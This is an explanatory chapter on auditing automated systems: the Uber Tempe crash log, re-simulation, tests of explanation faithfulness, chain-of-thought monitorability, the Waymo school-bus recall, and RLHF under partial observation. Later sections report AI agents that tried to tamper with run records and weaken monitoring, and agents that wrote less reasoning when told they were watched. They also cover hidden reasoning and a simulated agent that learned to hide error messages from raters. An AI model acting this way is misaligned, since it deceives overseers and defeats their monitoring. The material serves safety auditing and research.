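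The software never labelled her a pedestrian. Even if it had, it would not have assigned her a goal either, because it assigned none to pedestrians away from a crosswalk. It could still have predicted from her measured speed that she would cross, but only if it had kept detecting her as a pedestrian.

The car slowed from nearly 45 mph to 39 mph before impact. The plan column links that slowing to a right turn at the next junction, which the car had planned 3.6 seconds before impact. Someone with only a speed trace might conclude that the car had reacted to her.

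### The last moment for a full stop

The ADS's own rules limited its braking to a = 7 m/s² and the rate at which braking could build up to j = 5 m/s³. We can use these limits to calculate the last moment at which the car could have started braking and still stopped short of Herzberg. The calculation assumes that the brakes carry out the software's commands exactly and without delay, that the car brakes as hard and builds up braking as fast as the limits allow, and that it is not already slowing.

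Braking takes t₁ = a/j = 1.4 seconds to reach its maximum. The stopping distance from a speed v is the distance covered during that build-up plus the distance covered at full braking:

d = (v·t₁ − j·t₁³/6) + (v − j·t₁²/2)² / 2a

At 44.3 mph (19.8 m/s), the car travels 25.4 metres while the braking builds up, slowing to 14.9 m/s. It then needs another 15.9 metres to stop, for a total of about 41 metres. At a steady 19.8 m/s, it would have been 41 metres from the point of impact 2.1 seconds before the collision. Because it was slowing for the turn, it was at that distance slightly earlier, at about 2.2 seconds, based on the logged speeds.

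Both times fall between the log entries at 2.5 and 1.5 seconds, even if either is off by a tenth of a second. Throughout that period, the software classified Herzberg as a bicycle travelling along the next lane, clear of the car's path, so it had no reason to brake while braking could still have stopped the car. It detected an emergency about a second later, with 22 metres left.

Requiring a full stop is stricter than requiring the car to avoid a collision, because a car that only slows gives a pedestrian time to walk clear. The calculation gives the last moment when the car could still have stopped in time without relying on her movements.

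### Which change would have altered the outcome

Uber had programmed the automated driving system to withhold emergency braking for one second because it was concerned that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. After that second, the system would brake hard only if doing so could still prevent the collision. Removing the delay alone would probably have changed little. If the car had started braking 1.2 seconds before impact, within its own limits, it would have hit the pedestrian at about 35 mph instead of 39.

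The slow build-up of braking mattered more. After the crash, Uber raised the limit on it from 5 to 20 m/s³. With that limit and no delay, braking from 1.2 seconds before impact would have cut the impact speed to about 23 mph. To stop completely, the car would have had to start braking about 1.7 seconds before impact, when the log still showed a bicycle in the next lane. Without any limits, stopping from 1.2 seconds would have taken a constant 0.85 g. Police estimated that the car could brake at 0.92 g on that road, which would have left less than 2 metres to spare. A brake delay of a tenth of a second would have used up that margin.

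For the car to stop, the software had to predict a different path. The obvious rule to change was the one that discarded past positions, and Uber did change it, but that might not have been enough on its own if the software gave more weight to the object's assumed goal. The label "bicycle" held from 2.5 to 1.5 seconds before impact, so the software had a full second of unbroken history of something crossing the road. The log shows that it still predicted travel along the lane throughout that second. Only a run with that single rule changed would show whether keeping the history was enough.

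The Volvo had its own emergency braking, which switched off whenever Uber's system was on. Volvo simulated the crash with 20 variations of Herzberg's walking speed and angle. Its system would have started braking 1.4 seconds before impact and avoided her in 17 of the simulations, because braking gave her time to get past. In the other three, the car would have hit her at under 10 mph. Volvo was testing its own product, and the simulations assumed ideal sensors. Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, restaged the crash on a closed course with a standard car of the same model and a moving dummy. The car either avoided the dummy or slowed considerably, which makes Volvo's result easier to believe.

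The remaining change to consider is having an attentive operator. The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause of the crash and attributed several contributing factors to Uber's inadequate safety culture.

### What the video and the log each left out

The day after the crash, Tempe's police chief said, based on the car's video, that the collision would have been difficult to avoid (Jenkins, 2018, *Police Say Uber Is Likely Not at Fault*). Herzberg appears in the forward video only about two seconds before impact, shoes first, but the log shows that the radar detected her 5.6 seconds before impact.

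The video also understated how well a person could have seen. Investigators who visited the road at the same hour found it much easier to see there than the recording suggested. In a police test under the same lighting, an officer driving the SUV at 5 mph could make out a colleague with a bicycle from 637 feet away. People find video the easiest record to read, but here it was misleading about both the machine and the human. However, only the inward-facing camera showed that the operator looked down about six seconds before impact and looked up again with about one second left.

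The log does not show why the lidar's label kept changing, or why Uber's designers did not account for people who cross outside crosswalks. The designers had reason to expect jaywalkers, since Uber trained its operators to handle them and operators said they met them on the road. Investigators learned the reason for the one-second delay by asking Uber. The module that would have recorded the actions of the switched-off Volvo system was also empty. An auditor needs design documents and interviews for questions like these, and should write down which findings rest on the log and which on the company's explanation.

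Uber also supplied the data and, at the investigators' request, a playback of what the sensors had reported. A still image in KJZZ's *Preliminary Report* (2018) shows roughly what such a playback looks like, with coloured bands for distance and lines for the lanes and the car's path. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, the group that studied the ADS consisted of an NTSB investigator, the chief of staff of Uber's self-driving division and a technical adviser from Volvo. Investigators could check the car's speed against the Volvo modules, but they had no source outside Uber's own records for checking the labels. Nothing suggests that Uber altered the labels, which reflect poorly on the company.

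The ADS reported no sensor or system failure during the trip. That rules out faults the system could detect in itself, such as a dead sensor, but the labels could still have been wrong. An auditor should therefore not accept "no fault reported" as evidence that the software worked properly.

### Running the log through changed software

*Re-simulation* means feeding logged sensor data to changed software to see whether it would have decided differently. Uber did this with its September 2018 software and reported that the software classified Herzberg as a pedestrian from about 88 metres away, 4.5 seconds before the original impact. The software also predicted that she would cross, started braking with more than 4 seconds left and avoided the crash.

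In that result, the detection and the first command to brake are better supported than the avoided crash. Until the new software brakes, the recorded data are exactly what it would have received. After that, the car would be somewhere else and the log no longer contains the right input, so the avoided crash has to be inferred from a model of what would have happened next. In this case the model doesn't need to be very precise, because the car was about 78 metres away at 4 seconds and needed 41 metres to stop.

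The run doesn't show which change improved the result. The NTSB notes that the September version included changes not made in response to the crash. Uber's engineers also knew about the crash, and software that braked for every shadow would have passed the test. Uber reported no increase in false alarms, but it was then testing at up to 25 mph, and the crash happened at about 40 mph.

An auditor given a result like this should ask for more replays. The old software, given the same data, should reproduce the original labels and times; if it doesn't, the replay is faulty. Neither NTSB account mentions this check. Testing each change separately would show which one mattered, and running the new software on ordinary drives would show how often it braked unnecessarily. Uber's cars had covered that route about 50,000 times, so the company should have had plenty of recordings to use.

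Regulators still have to weigh company estimates of this kind. In NHTSA's investigation of Tesla's driving software, Tesla concluded from its own analysis that an updated system for detecting when conditions such as glare had degraded the cameras "may have affected" 3 of 9 incidents, which is a much weaker claim than that it would have prevented them.

### When the car leaves the recorded path

To simulate what would have happened after a different decision, a simulator has to produce sensor data that nobody recorded. One approach rebuilds the scene in three dimensions from the log and renders it from the car's new position. Another uses a generative model to produce new camera images from a starting frame and an abstract description of the scene. *NVIDIA OmniDreams* (2026), which presents a generative model, describes reconstruction as well suited to what-if tests within the corridor that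 the original car recorded. For a specific crash, an auditor should generally prefer reconstruction, because a generative model may add details that were not in the real scene.

The other road users are also a problem. *DriveE2E* (2025) replays them exactly as recorded, which keeps their movements realistic and repeatable, but they don't react to the simulated car. In *AETHER*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) measured the effect by running four driving systems through 656 pairs of simulated episodes, once with replayed traffic and once with traffic that could brake. With replayed traffic, 195 episodes ended in a collision that was not the tested car's fault, nearly always a rear-end collision. With reactive traffic, only 9 did. Collisions that were the car's fault rose from 113 to 139, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

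This matters for a case like Tempe, where the question is whether a car should have braked earlier. If the simulated car brakes earlier than it did in the log, a replayed car is likely to hit it from behind, so the simulation can make the right decision look dangerous. Li and colleagues add that nobody has tested whether their reactive traffic behaves like real traffic.

The simulator also marks a step as trusted if the car is within 2 or 3 metres of its recorded line, depending on the driving system, and within 10 degrees of its recorded heading. Overall, 78% of steps qualified, but only 64% of the at-fault collisions happened in a trusted step, so simulator errors could have caused the other 36%.

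The 2 or 3 metres is how far the car can stray from its recorded path before its software detects objects noticeably worse than it does in images rendered from that path. Detection is already worse in those rendered images than in real ones. The UniAD system, for example, scored 0.265 for detection on images rendered from the recorded path and 0.380 on real images. If the software misses a pedestrian in such a simulation, an auditor has to check whether it detects her in the original recording.

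*FlowSim* (Wu, Marcos-Ramiro et al., 2026) uses a more direct test of a simulator. It runs the same unmodified driving system on real and simulated data for the same moment, then compares what the system detects and where it plans to go. The test doesn't measure how realistic the images look. It also doesn't measure whether the system is right, because a good simulation should reproduce the system's mistakes. An auditor can demand this comparison before accepting any what-if result.

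### When there is no object list

Uber's system was *modular*, with separate parts for labelling objects, predicting their paths and planning the car's motion. Each part passed on a result that people could read, so investigators could identify the step that failed. An *end-to-end* system is a single network, so it lacks the interfaces that let engineers test each module (Motzkus and Bernhard, 2026, *Driving the Wrong Way*). To fix a failure, engineers have to collect more data and retrain the network, guided mostly by guesswork.

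The first two steps of a reconstruction stay the same, since the clocks and the raw sensor data are still there. The plan is still there too, sometimes in more detail. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving*, Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues (2026) built a planner that takes one front camera's image, the car's recent motion and a route instruction such as "turn left". It proposes a set of possible paths, scores them all and picks the best. If the planner's operator logs the proposals and scores, an auditor can tell whether the network never proposed stopping, or proposed it and scored it badly.

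The labels and predicted paths in the middle of the Tempe table are missing. Some end-to-end systems produce a list of detected objects as an extra output, which is worth recording. But Gagvani and colleagues caution that such outputs reveal little about how the network works inside. For example, the list might include a pedestrian whom the planner ignored.

They instead use a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that re-expresses the planner's internal numbers as a small set of active features, each of which ideally stands for one thing. Groups of these features matched the route instruction in 98.3% of scenes and also separated slow driving from fast. But the planner receives the route instruction and recent motion as inputs, so these results are less useful to an auditor than they sound. When the team recombined 9,000 images with different instructions and motion histories, the image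 alone accounted for 14.3% of the variation in the features, and its interactions with the other inputs accounted for another 18.5%. The remaining variation, about two thirds, did not depend on the image. A feature that looks like "stopping for a hazard" could therefore reflect only that the car was already slowing, as the Tempe car was for its turn.

To separate the two, they edited only the image, for example by changing a traffic light or a stop sign, and recorded which features responded. They also turned single features up and down and found that the planned path shifted predictably, with more braking or a tighter curve. Motzkus and Bernhard work with planners that score each candidate path for things like collision avoidance and obeying traffic lights. They replace a feature with its average value and measure how much each score changes. After a crash, an auditor could use this method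 to look for the features that gave the chosen path a high score. People still name the features, largely by looking at the scenes that activate them most, so a feature that affects a score can still have the wrong name.

The final step changes most with a neural network. Uber's engineers could, in principle, alter one rule and leave the others alone, but retraining a network can alter its behaviour everywhere. Running the crash through the retrained network therefore shows whether it does better, but very little about why the old one failed. To find out why, the auditor has to keep the old network and change the input, for example by removing the bicycle, adding a crosswalk or turning night into day, and see which changes alter the planned path.

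*Cam2Sim* (2026) ran its end-to-end system three times in each setting because identical runs could give different results. The system failed every run on a standard simulator's images and completed every run on images reconstructed from the real scene, so a failure in simulation may be due to the images. Three runs are enough to show a difference that large, but not to find a rare fault. A system that fails one run in ten will complete all three runs 73% of the time.

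A much faster method from Wu and colleagues skips the images and predicts the network's internal numbers directly, in 0.04 to 0.06 seconds a step. The simulator receives the positions of surrounding road users as part of its input, and the part of the network that processes sensor data never runs. The method may be fine for studying how a car plans around people it has detected, but it could not have reproduced the failure in Tempe, where the software had Herzberg's position from the start and kept misclassifying her.

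## Testing whether an explanation is true

An explanation is *faithful* if it names what actually produced a decision. Many explanations are only plausible, because they name something a sensible driver or doctor would have reacted to. In Tempe, it was plausible that the car slowed for Elaine Herzberg, but the log indicated that it slowed for a planned turn. An end-to-end network may leave no such log entry, so an auditor has to treat the explanation as a prediction and test it.

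The basic test is to remove or change the cause given in the explanation, run the system again, and compare the effect with that of an equally large change elsewhere.

| Explanation | Example | Change to make | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution map | These 12 lidar points mattered most | Delete those points | Delete 12 other points on the same object |
| Counterfactual | Without this return, the car would not have slowed | Delete that return only | Delete a neighbouring return |
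| Internal concept | A "red light" feature was active | Turn the feature down | Turn down another, equally active feature |
| Written reason | "Slowing for the pedestrian" | Edit the sentence; separately, remove the pedestrian from the images | Reword the sentence without changing its meaning; remove another object |

A counterfactual explanation predicts the result of an experiment, so the auditor can test it by running that experiment. If deleting a lidar return doesn't change the system's decision, the radar signal alone may have been enough to produce it, so the auditor should delete the two signals separately and then together.

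To test an explanation that refers to internal concepts, the auditor can edit features, as in the driving-planner experiments described earlier. Comparing the result with the effect of editing another feature matters because a large enough edit to almost any part of a network will change its output.

### Maps of which points mattered

An attribution map, often called a saliency map when it covers an image, colours each point or pixel by its importance to a decision. Schinagl, Krispel and colleagues (2022), in *OccAM's Laser*, produced such maps for lidar without access to the inside of the detector. Their method divides space into 20 cm cubes, deletes the points in a random selection of cubes, and runs the detector on what remains. It then scores how closely the new result matches the original object in label, confidence, position, size and angle. After 3,000 rounds, a point's importance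 is the average score over the rounds that kept it:

ψⱼ = E[S | point j kept]

Distant objects have fewer points, so the method deletes less of them. One scene took about 50 seconds on a desktop computer.

The most closely studied detector, PointPillars, relied heavily on licence plates to recognise cars, because plates reflect laser light strongly. For pedestrians, it relied on the outline of the head and shoulders. When the detector mistook a trailer for a car, the map highlighted the trailer's licence plate.

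These maps may be wrong, so the team tested them by deleting points, starting with those ranked most important, and rerunning the detector. Detection worsened faster than when they deleted points at random. It worsened more slowly than random when they started with the least important points. They drew the random points only from inside detected objects. If they had drawn from the whole scene, most of the points would have come from empty road, and even a poor map would have done better than random deletion.

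### A small example

All the numbers in this example are invented. A detector finds a pedestrian from 60 lidar points with a confidence of 0.90, and the car brakes for any pedestrian detected with a confidence above 0.50. An importance map marks 12 points on the head and shoulders as the most important.

| Points deleted | Confidence | Drop |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | – |
| The 12 marked points | 0.35 | 0.55 |
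| 12 scattered points, average of 19 tries | 0.78 | 0.12 |
| 12 points in one clump elsewhere on the body, average of 19 tries | 0.60 | 0.30 |

Only 0.25 of the 0.55 drop is specific to the head and shoulders. The marked points sit together, so deleting them leaves a hole, and a hole of the same size elsewhere on the body causes a drop of 0.30. Comparing them only with scattered points therefore makes the head and shoulders look more important than they are.

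That 0.25 could still be luck. If none of the 19 other clumps lowers the confidence as far as 0.35, the marked clump ranks first out of 20, which would happen by chance one time in 20. The auditor should also run the reverse test, keeping the 12 marked points and deleting the other 48. If the confidence stays high, the marked points are enough on their own. If it drops sharply, the detector also needed other points.

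### When the altered input looks like nothing real

When an auditor deletes a pedestrian's points from a laser scan, the beams that hit her return nothing, which leaves a pedestrian-shaped gap in the background. If she had actually walked away, those beams would have hit the road or a wall behind her. A detector trained on real scans may react to the gap. Schinagl and colleagues found that their detector still reported some objects after they had deleted every point inside the objects' bounding boxes, and they traced detections in empty boxes to distinctive gaps in the ground points. An auditor who overlooked this might conclude that the points on the object had never mattered.

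The auditor can also overestimate the importance of the deleted part when the network fails simply because an input is strange.

This complicates the test proposed for the San Francisco bus. Deleting the returns from under the bus shows what the car would have done if its lidar had missed the feet. To find out what it would have done with nobody there, the auditor also has to fill in the returns that the road beyond would have sent back. The auditor can check this method by cutting and refilling a patch of empty road in the same way. If the car's behaviour changes, the editing is disturbing the software.

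For camera images, generative models can now fill in the area where an object was removed. Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, had five people rate three such tools. The best averaged 4.61 out of 5, against 3.65 and 3.40, and it also erased shadows and reflections that could reveal a removed object. The team then discarded scenes with visible traces, such as the red glow of a deleted car's tail lights. Human ratings are a sensible filter, but they cannot rule out traces that only a network can detect.

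### A feature that experts cannot see

Radiologists generally believed that nobody could tell a patient's race from a scan. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained neural networks to predict patients' self-reported race from three large collections of chest X-rays, along with CT scans, mammograms and X-rays of hands and necks. They tested the networks on unseen patients from the same collection and on different collections.

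AUC measures a network's accuracy as the chance that it gives a higher score to a random member of a group than to a random non-member. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect sorting gives 1. The networks' AUCs were 0.91 to 0.99 on X-rays, 0.87 to 0.96 on chest CT scans and 0.81 on mammograms.

The team then tested the explanations a doctor might suggest. Body-mass index alone scored 0.55, and the diagnoses attached to the X-rays scored at most 0.61. Age, sex, disease and build together scored about 0.65. Removing bone-density information left the score for Black patients at about 0.95.

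Degrading the images reduced the networks' accuracy surprisingly little. A high-pass filter keeps fine texture and discards broad shapes, and the networks still did well on filtered images in which a person could no longer make out any anatomy. A low-pass filter does the reverse, and it hurt accuracy badly only once the images were visibly very degraded. In most cases, the networks did almost as well with one ninth of an image as with the whole. Covering the regions marked by saliency maps lowered the score, but it stayed at 0.67 or above, so those regions were only part of the cause.

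Some of these results come from networks trained on the filtered images. They show that the filtered images still contain the information, but a network trained on complete images might rely on something else.

An X-ray is already an accurate picture, and a radiologist can look at every part of it, but experts still cannot point to the feature that lets a network identify a patient's race. An auditor therefore cannot run the basic test of removing that feature. An auditor can still check outcomes, such as whether a diagnostic network misses disease more often in one group. Gichoya and colleagues cite earlier work in which chest X-ray models wrongly labelled Black and female patients healthy more often than white and male patients. Their own result shows that a diagnostic network *could* use race as a shortcut, but it doesn't show that any network does.

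Follow-up work suggests that models predict race from a mixture of cues. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* reports that networks predicted age and sex well from ultrasound videos of the heart, but predicted race less accurately and generalised poorly between institutions. The experiments suggested that the networks predicted other characteristics that differ between groups and used those as a shortcut. William Lotter (2024), in *Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays*, found that the settings used to take and process the images affected the predictions. Velichkovska, Gjoreski and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in vital signs?*, found that models could also learn race or ethnicity from vital signs alone.

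### Reasons written by driving models

In a self-driving car, a *vision-language-action* (VLA) model takes in camera images, writes one or more sentences about the scene and then produces a path for the car. "Slow down for the pedestrian" is a faithful reason only if the pedestrian caused the slowing. If the model's makers also present the sentence as a step in the decision, the path should depend on the sentence's content.

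Manalu and colleagues tested four of these models. They kept the images fixed, replaced the model's own sentence with an edited one and measured how far the path moved on average. Some edits changed the meaning, for instance from "nudge left" to "nudge right". Others deleted the text or replaced it with meaningless filler. Because a model might react to any change of wording, the team subtracted the movement D that a harmless paraphrase caused:

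Δ = D(edited, original) − D(paraphrase, original)

The path of NVIDIA's Alpamayo-1.5 responded most to the meaning of its text. Rewriting the model's decision moved the path 0.64 metres more than a paraphrase did, which is 19% of the movement caused by blanking the cameras. The other two model families, AutoVLA and ORION, needed some text to be there, but its content hardly mattered. Deleting the text or replacing it with filler had an effect of about 16% on the same scale, while changing its meaning had an effect of only about 3%.

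A small effect isn't necessarily unsafe. If the cameras show a clear road and someone has planted a sentence about a pedestrian, the car arguably should rely on its cameras. But a sentence that has little effect on the car's path can't explain much of it.

The team also checked whether each model's path matched its unedited sentence. AutoVLA's did in 187 of 202 scenes on one dataset and 66 of 74 on another. Alpamayo-1.5's matched in 71 of 155 scenes and that of its predecessor, Alpamayo-R1, in 59 of 121, about as often as expected by chance. The measure may be unfair to the Alpamayo models because it uses only the end of the path. A car that nudges left around a truck and returns to its lane ends up roughly where it would have been anyway. Auditors should also measure the path during the manoeuvre.

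AutoVLA's words matched its path more than 90% of the time, yet changing the words barely changed the path. Most likely, the model produces both from the same images and instructions, and the words have little effect on the path. Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) formalize the general point in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* If a model really decides through its written steps, each step will be consistent with the ones before it and with the path. But a model can pass all of these consistency checks and still compute the path in some other way.

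They also compared versions of Alpamayo from before and after reinforcement learning (training by reward) on 200 scenes. The later version often drove closer to the human driver's path even where its written reasoning had not changed or had got worse. According to *Commit2Drive* (2026), some developers now use monitors that flag mismatches between the written reasoning and the car's path while it is driving. These monitors should catch some errors, but they would pass most of AutoVLA's scenes.

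Manalu and colleagues tested whether the reasons depend on the scene by editing the images. In 425 cases across three models, they removed the object that a model had named as its reason and ran the model again. The new text never cited the missing object, which is some evidence that the reasons do depend on the scene. But the path did not always change to match the new text. In one scene, Alpamayo-1.5 changed its text from nudging right around a stopped truck to nudging left for another vehicle, while its path stayed about the same.

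An auditor who removes only the objects named in a model's explanation will miss any cause the model left out. *Seeing Is Not Steering* (2026) cites work in which small changes to the image altered Alpamayo-R1's actions, in some cases enough to cause a collision, while its written explanation stayed the same. The auditor should therefore also remove or alter things the explanation doesn't mention.

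### Visible reasoning in language models

Many language models write out intermediate steps, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer. A simple way to test whether a chain of thought is faithful is to ask the same question with and without a hint that points to a particular answer. If the hint changes the answer, the chain of thought should mention the hint. Yanda Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) found in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in about 25% of such cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%.

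Those models are now old, and newer ones pose a further difficulty because they can do more of their reasoning without writing it down. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, published its latest tests on 2 December 2026. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening, some faster than expected.

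One of the tests measures the difficulty of maths problems a model can solve without writing out its working. It rates difficulty by how long a strong competition student would take. The Chinese news outlet 凤凰网科技 reported in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems rated at about 40 minutes, while the best earlier model solved problems rated at about 6 minutes.

*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* reports a similar result from a wider set of tasks, with a time horizon of probably 15 to 40 minutes. However, Astra scored near the upper limit of that test, and the range could be as wide as 8 minutes to an hour. Using data up to April 2026, the same researchers had predicted that models might pass 7 minutes by 2028.

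For problems within that range, the written steps may not be the ones that produced the answer. An auditor can ask the model to answer without writing any steps. If it still succeeds, it didn't need them, though it may have used them when they were there. For problems well beyond the range, the model probably has to do some of the work in writing, so the written steps deserve more trust.

AISI also told models to leave particular content out of their reasoning. Recent models did this better than earlier ones but struggled to keep doing so over tens of thousands of words. Because the models were instructed to do this, the result doesn't show how often they leave things out unprompted.

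OpenAI's position has shifted within a year. In March 2026 it published *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good*. By September, The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* had quoted the company's own documentation on a "substantial decrease" in monitorability. In November, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) linked models' improved ability to reason without writing out their steps to their growing skill at predicting text. It also found that reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can increase models' control over their chains of thought. Unwritten reasoning ability and chain-of-thought control are both imperfect measures of how easily people can monitor a model, but OpenAI expects monitoring to get harder as models improve.

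Telling an AI that it is being monitored can also change its explanation. According to 凤凰网科技, OpenAI found that agents wrote noticeably less reasoning when told that a monitor was present. An auditor should compare runs with and without that warning.

### Using explanations that may be wrong

An explanation can help someone find a fault even if it isn't completely faithful. The lidar map that highlighted a trailer's licence plate gave engineers something specific to test. If the map had been wrong, they would have lost only the time it took to run the detector again.

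Written reasoning has exposed more serious problems. OpenAI reported that Astra agents had tried to tamper with records of their own runs and to weaken the monitoring of internal work. According to 凤凰网科技, their reasoning remained transparent in those cases, and METR, an outside evaluator, found no evidence that they had successfully tampered with the reasoning itself. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), whose authors include researchers at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, accepts that reading a model's reasoning misses some misbehaviour and recommends using it alongside other methods. Jordan Taylor, the first author of AISI's December report, wrote in a personal post earlier in 2026 that AIs that deliberately do bad things "can usually be caught", for example by reading their reasoning. AISI still considers monitoring useful, particularly for behaviour that is hard to hide or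 that takes long reasoning to carry out.

This is a good argument for using explanations to search for faults, but not to clear a system. A written plan to delete a log is reason enough to investigate, whether or not the plan caused the action. A chain of thought with nothing suspicious in it is much weaker evidence, because the model may have left out the important part. Likewise, a car deserves a closer look if its path contradicts its stated reason, but it may have been reacting to something else even if the two match. An audit report should state which explanations held up in a re-run and which served only as leads.

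## Supervising with less information than the machine has

Someone who has to approve a machine's next move often sees less than the machine does and may have only seconds to decide, whereas an auditor can take weeks to test an explanation.

On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car stopped for a school bus in Austin, Texas. The bus was picking up children on the other side of an undivided road, with its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. Texas law requires drivers to stay stopped while a bus displays those signals. The car sent a question to a *remote assistant*, a person who gives a driverless car information or advice from a distance: "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant, in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out. There was no crash. NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle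 Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), describes these events but does not yet give a cause.

### What the assistant had to go on

The report does not describe what was on the assistant's screen. The stop arms were on the side of the bus facing the car's lanes, so the car's cameras were probably well placed to record them. But the assistant may have received only a still image, in which a flashing lamp can look dark. Three drivers had passed the bus in the lane between it and the Waymo car, and a fourth passed before the assistant answered. If the picture was poor, the assistant may well have taken the moving traffic as a sign that the bus was not loading.

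The question combined two things, so "no" could mean that the vehicle wasn't a school bus, that it was a school bus with its signals off, or that the assistant couldn't see any signals. The car set off on that answer, whichever of these the assistant meant. The report leaves out whether the assistant could have chosen "can't tell" and how confident the car's own software was that it had stopped for a loading bus.

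The preliminary report also doesn't give the times of the question and the answer. School Bus Fleet's *Senate Report* describes an inquiry by Senator Edward Markey, who found that the delay between car and assistant varied widely across companies and that each company set its own limit for a dangerous delay. Every company refused to disclose how often its assistants intervene, so outsiders can't work out how often they are wrong. Waymo was the only company with assistants overseas, and a substantial share of its assistants had no US driving licence. The assistant in this case answered from Michigan, so overseas staffing can't explain the answer, and the preliminary report doesn't mention whether the assistant had a licence.

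Some press accounts went further than the evidence. Shepardson (2026) wrote in *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* that the passing cars prompted the question, but the NTSB gives only the order of events. School Bus Fleet's headline, *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo's Illegal School Bus Passing* (2026), states a finding that the NTSB has not made. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, the safety researcher Philip Koopman expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months, which would mean 2027 or early 2028.

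Investigators could show the same images, for the same length of time, to other assistants who don't know what happened. If most of them also answer "No", the view or the question caused the error. If most answer "Yes", it's more likely that the original assistant made a mistake. Repeating the test with video instead of a still, or with the question split in two, would show which change helps. These tests require the operator to have stored what the assistant saw and when, which the car's sensor log won't contain.

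The safety operator in Tempe had the opposite problem, since she had a full view of the road but wasn't watching it. Remote assistants also do more than answer questions. After the Santa Monica crash, one called 911 and directed the car to the kerb, according to the NTSB.

### The recall

Waymo had changed its software for school buses two months before the January incident. NHTSA opened the first federal investigation, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), after a media report about a car in Atlanta. On 22 September 2025 that car stopped for a bus, then drove around the front of the bus and past its stop arm, near children who were getting off. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* traces the defect to software released on or after 20 August 2025.

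Waymo updated the cars on 17 November and said it believed they now did better than human drivers around school buses, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). Human drivers are a low standard, since five of them also passed the bus in Austin on 12 January. The formal recall in December covered 3,067 vehicles.

The violations continued, and by late January the Austin school district had documented 23, all recorded by cameras on its buses (Education Week, 2026). The district had asked Waymo to keep its cars away from schools at pick-up and drop-off times until it could rule out further violations, but Waymo refused.

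On 9 November 2026 NHTSA opened a *recall query*, an investigation of whether a recall fixed the defect, into 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Most of the incidents happened after Waymo said the fix was complete, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). NHTSA will also look for the causes of the later incidents, and it should separate the cases where a person advised the car from those where nobody did. On 12 January the car stopped, so better detection of school buses would not have helped if the software still let a mistaken "No" release the car.

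### When people's ratings train the system

A wrong answer from a remote assistant affects one car, but when developers train a system on people's answers, the system can learn to produce whatever those people mistakenly approve of. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), people compare pairs of a system's runs, a program learns to predict which run they prefer, and developers train the system to produce runs that the program predicts people will prefer. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) works out what happens when the system sees the full situation and the rater sees only part of it.

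Let G(s) be the true value of a run s. The rater sees part of the run, guesses the rest and arrives at an expected value, G_obs(s). The rater prefers run 1 to run 2 with probability

P = σ(β[G_obs(s₁) − G_obs(s₂)])

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), and a larger β means a more consistent rater. A *policy* is the system's rule for choosing actions. Averaging over a policy's runs gives its true value J and its apparent value J_obs. If the same run always looks the same to the rater, standard RLHF with unlimited comparisons favours the policy with the highest apparent value.

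The rater overestimates a run by E⁺ = max(0, G_obs − G) and underestimates it by E⁻ = max(0, G − G_obs). Lang and colleagues use the averages of these errors to define two failures, each relative to the policy that is truly best:

- *Deceptive inflation*: the policy has a higher apparent value, and raters overestimate it more.
- *Overjustification*: the policy has a lower true value, and raters underestimate it less.

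An invented example shows both. Policy A installs a program correctly but leaves a warning in the log that looks alarming but is harmless. Policy B skips a step that the log doesn't cover and prints a long, reassuring report. Each policy does the same thing every time.

| | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| True value | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Value the rater sees | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| Overestimate | 0 | 0.3 |
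| Underestimate | 0.1 | 0 |

Training favours B, although its true value is 0.2 lower than A's. B meets the definition of deceptive inflation because it looks better than A (0.9 against 0.7) and is overestimated by more (0.3 against 0). It also meets that of overjustification because its true value is lower (0.6 against 0.8) and it is underestimated by less (0 against 0.1).

With β = 10, the rater prefers B in 88% of comparisons, whereas a rater who saw everything would prefer A equally often. Collecting 10,000 comparisons instead of 100 would measure the rater's mistaken preference more precisely but would not correct it.

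Lang and colleagues prove that at least one of the two failures must occur whenever RLHF picks a policy that isn't truly best over one that is. The reason is simple arithmetic:

J_obs = J + average overestimate − average underestimate

A worse policy can look better only if the overestimate rises or the underestimate falls. In the example, the two changes total 0.4, which turns a true deficit of 0.2 into an apparent lead of 0.2.

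Both definitions are broader than their names suggest. Deceptive inflation requires no intention to deceive. Overjustification is meant to describe giving up value in order to look good, as when a student spends a whole weekly meeting explaining last week's work and leaves no time to plan the next week's. But the definition doesn't require that the loss led to the better appearance. B would count even if writing its long report lost no value and all the loss came from the skipped step.

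Making raters more suspicious doesn't reliably solve the problem. In one simulation, an agent installing software learned to hide error messages when the simulated rater trusted a log with no errors too much. In another, the rater was too suspicious of a silent log, and the agent learned to fill the log with details the rater would rather not have read.

### When more ratings do not help

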